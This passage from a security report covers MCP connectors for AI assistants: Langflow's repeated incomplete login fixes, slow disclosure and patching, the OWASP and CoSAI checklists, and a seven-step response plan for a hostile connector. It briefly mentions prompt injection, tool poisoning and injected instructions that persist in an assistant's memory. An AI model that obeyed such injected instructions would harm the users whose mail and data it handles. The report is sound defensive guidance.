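The count of 24 is certainly too low for the flaws that were public by then. The dataset omits the critical flaw in the MCP Inspector and another in a program called mcp-remote, though the paper mentions both elsewhere. Two people checked 30 of the excluded records, but they could not find records that the search never returned.

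The search also depends on wording. In August 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* described a flaw in the MCP login function of Langflow, its open-source program for building agents. The flaw's CVE description mentions "improper authentication" but not MCP, so the researchers' search would have missed it.

The catalogue omits flaws that developers fix quietly. It also leaves out prompt injection and tool poisoning, and it ends before the OX disclosures of April 2026. The researchers maintain a larger version online. The original 24 entries help readers learn which mistakes recur, but they are not enough to determine whether MCP is getting safer, especially since 20 of them are dated only by year.

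### Langflow's incomplete repair

Langflow can offer the workflows people build in it as MCP tools. For convenience, it had an automatic login that gave any visitor a superuser account, which has full control.

In July 2026 this became a critical entry in the CVE catalogue. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains that versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 issued long-lived superuser tokens to anyone who could reach the program over the network if automatic login was on, which was the default. IBM warned that an attacker could use the token with a function that ran submitted code to take over the server. Version 1.10.1 was supposed to fix the login.

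At the end of October, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws in Langflow versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One let strangers bypass the login, and the other let them run code. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes a bulletin in which IBM attributes one flaw to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" and links another to the listing of MCP tools.

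Trent explains that the earlier repairs shortened the life of the tokens but still let an anonymous visitor get one. The shorter life was little obstacle, because the visitor could request another token whenever the first expired. A test before each release that called the login function without a password and checked that the call was refused would have exposed the problem.

Langflow had made a similar mistake in the MCP login function that IBM described in August. The function required a key for certain settings but not for the default, "none", so under some configurations it treated an anonymous caller as a superuser. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation" as well.

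Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default. This is a better repair, but it can lock out operators who have not prepared their accounts for passwords, which may explain why the developers had avoided it. Operators could also easily choose the wrong update, because version 1.12.8 came out on the same day, 22 October, and still had both critical flaws.

Another repair followed version 1.13.0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes another serious flaw, published on 3 December, that lets a logged-in user reach other people's data. Version 1.13.1 fixes it. A careful operator had to upgrade five times in under five months, counting the 1.11.0 release that IBM (2026) recommended on 31 July and the 1.11.2 release in August.

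The Hacker News found neither of the critical October flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as of its 30 October update. Six other Langflow flaws were already listed. Metasploit, a public testing toolkit, has a module that uses the login bypass to list a server's tools. The module does not run code on the server, but it makes exposed servers easy to find.

### From discovery to an installed fix

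Someone who finds a flaw has to reach the maintainer, who has to confirm the flaw, then write and release a fix. Each user then has to install the new version. For many connectors, reports fail to reach the maintainer.

Padilla filed 68 security advisories during about ten weeks of research on live MCP servers, mostly through GitHub's private reporting system. Most of the server authors were individuals, and many had no security contact or procedure for handling a report. Where private reporting was unavailable, Padilla had to open an issue on the project's page. Anyone can read an issue on a public project, so it is safer to use one only to ask for a private contact address.

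Some developers released a fix within 24 hours, while others did not reply for weeks. A few had abandoned the project but left the server running. When Padilla wrote, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication. Padilla had not yet published response rates, so the advisories do not show what share of the flaws were fixed. Some servers also disappear before the warning arrives, and the same faulty code can return at a new address.

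An abandoned connector's author will never repair its flaws. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. A company that depends on an abandoned one can replace it, pay someone to maintain a copy, or isolate it well enough that the flaw does little harm. Checking for a security contact and a recent release before installation takes a few minutes and avoids most of these problems.

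A public flaw can stay open for a long time, even in a well-known product. On 12 January, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Langflow* (2026) listed CVE-2026-0768, a flaw that lets a stranger run commands, with no patch available. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using it.

Flaws in shared code take even longer to repair because, after the maintainers of an MCP SDK release a fix, every connector's author has to adopt it and publish a new version before users benefit. Published advice can be wrong, too. For one flaw in the TypeScript SDK, He and colleagues list 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the fixed version. Administrators should check the maintainers' notice before relying on a version number.

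A company that pins its connectors has to install repairs by hand, so it needs a quick way to approve updates and somebody to read security notices every week. The obvious person for this is the owner listed for each connector in the inventory.

AI has made the queue of reports longer, because scans like the one by Zha and colleagues can produce reports far faster than maintainers can handle them. AI can also help write the repairs, but someone with the right to publish the connector still has to accept them, and an abandoned project has no one to do that.

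### Two checklists

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, began an MCP Top 10 in 2025. In 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published longer guidance that sorts threats into twelve categories. Both cover weak logins, excessive permissions, injected commands, hostile text, tampered software and missing logs.

The OWASP list has separate entries for leaked tokens and for "shadow" servers that nobody registered, which makes it a good agenda for a first meeting. CoSAI's categories include network isolation and resource exhaustion, which don't have separate entries among OWASP's ten. Its detail suits a team designing a system. The travel company could start with OWASP's list and consult CoSAI's guidance before building its own connector.

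Padilla's study uses a third list, the MCP Security Top 10, which has no connection with OWASP. "MCP08" means weak authentication in Padilla's list and missing audit records in OWASP's 2025 version, so a supplier that claims to have passed MCP08 should say which list it means.

There is no good evidence yet that following either checklist reduces incidents. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a company that starts keeping logs will find attacks it would have missed before, so its record may look worse. The case for the checklists is indirect. They cover the input checks that were missing in three quarters of the flaws in He and colleagues' dataset, and those checks have long worked in other software.

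Langflow shows how a checklist can mislead. After July, its developers could have ticked an item such as "automatic login repaired". Such a tick is much more reliable if somebody has tried to get in without a password.

### When a connector turns out to be hostile

The company should decide the order of its response beforehand, since the person who discovers the problem may be alone and in a hurry.

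1. Stop the connector. For a local one, the administrator disables it in every copy of the assistant and cuts its container off from the network, but does not delete it. For a remote one such as the mailbox connector, cancelling its tokens comes first, since they can outlast its removal.
2. Replace every password and key the connector could have read. If it ran outside a sandbox, that includes the passwords saved on the laptop. The administrator should do this from a different machine, or the connector may capture the new ones.
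3. Save the evidence. This means the package, the approved and current tool definitions, the host's log, and the records of outside services, which may delete them after a few weeks.
4. Work out what it reached. The search starts from the first date on which the connector could have been hostile and covers every session that loaded its tool list, not just those that called its tools. The administrator also checks for new entries in configuration files, new forwarding rules in the mailbox and altered figures in the expenses file.
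5. Tell the people affected. If personal data such as a passport scan has leaked, EU law normally gives the company 72 hours from discovery to notify the data protection authority, so this step cannot wait for a complete investigation. The registry and any firm whose name the connector misused should hear as well.
6. Clean up. The administrator rebuilds any machine on which the connector ran unconfined, and deletes the assistant's saved conversations and memory from the affected period once copies are safe. Otherwise an injected instruction could return with the next session.
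7. Reconnect slowly. The replacement goes through the same checks as a new connector, starting with read-only access, and the administrator adds a test for whatever the earlier checks missed.

Stopping the connector at once may alert the attacker and make the investigation harder. A large company with a security team might watch the attacker for a few hours first. The travel company has no such team, and the attacker could take more of its employees' mail every hour it waits.
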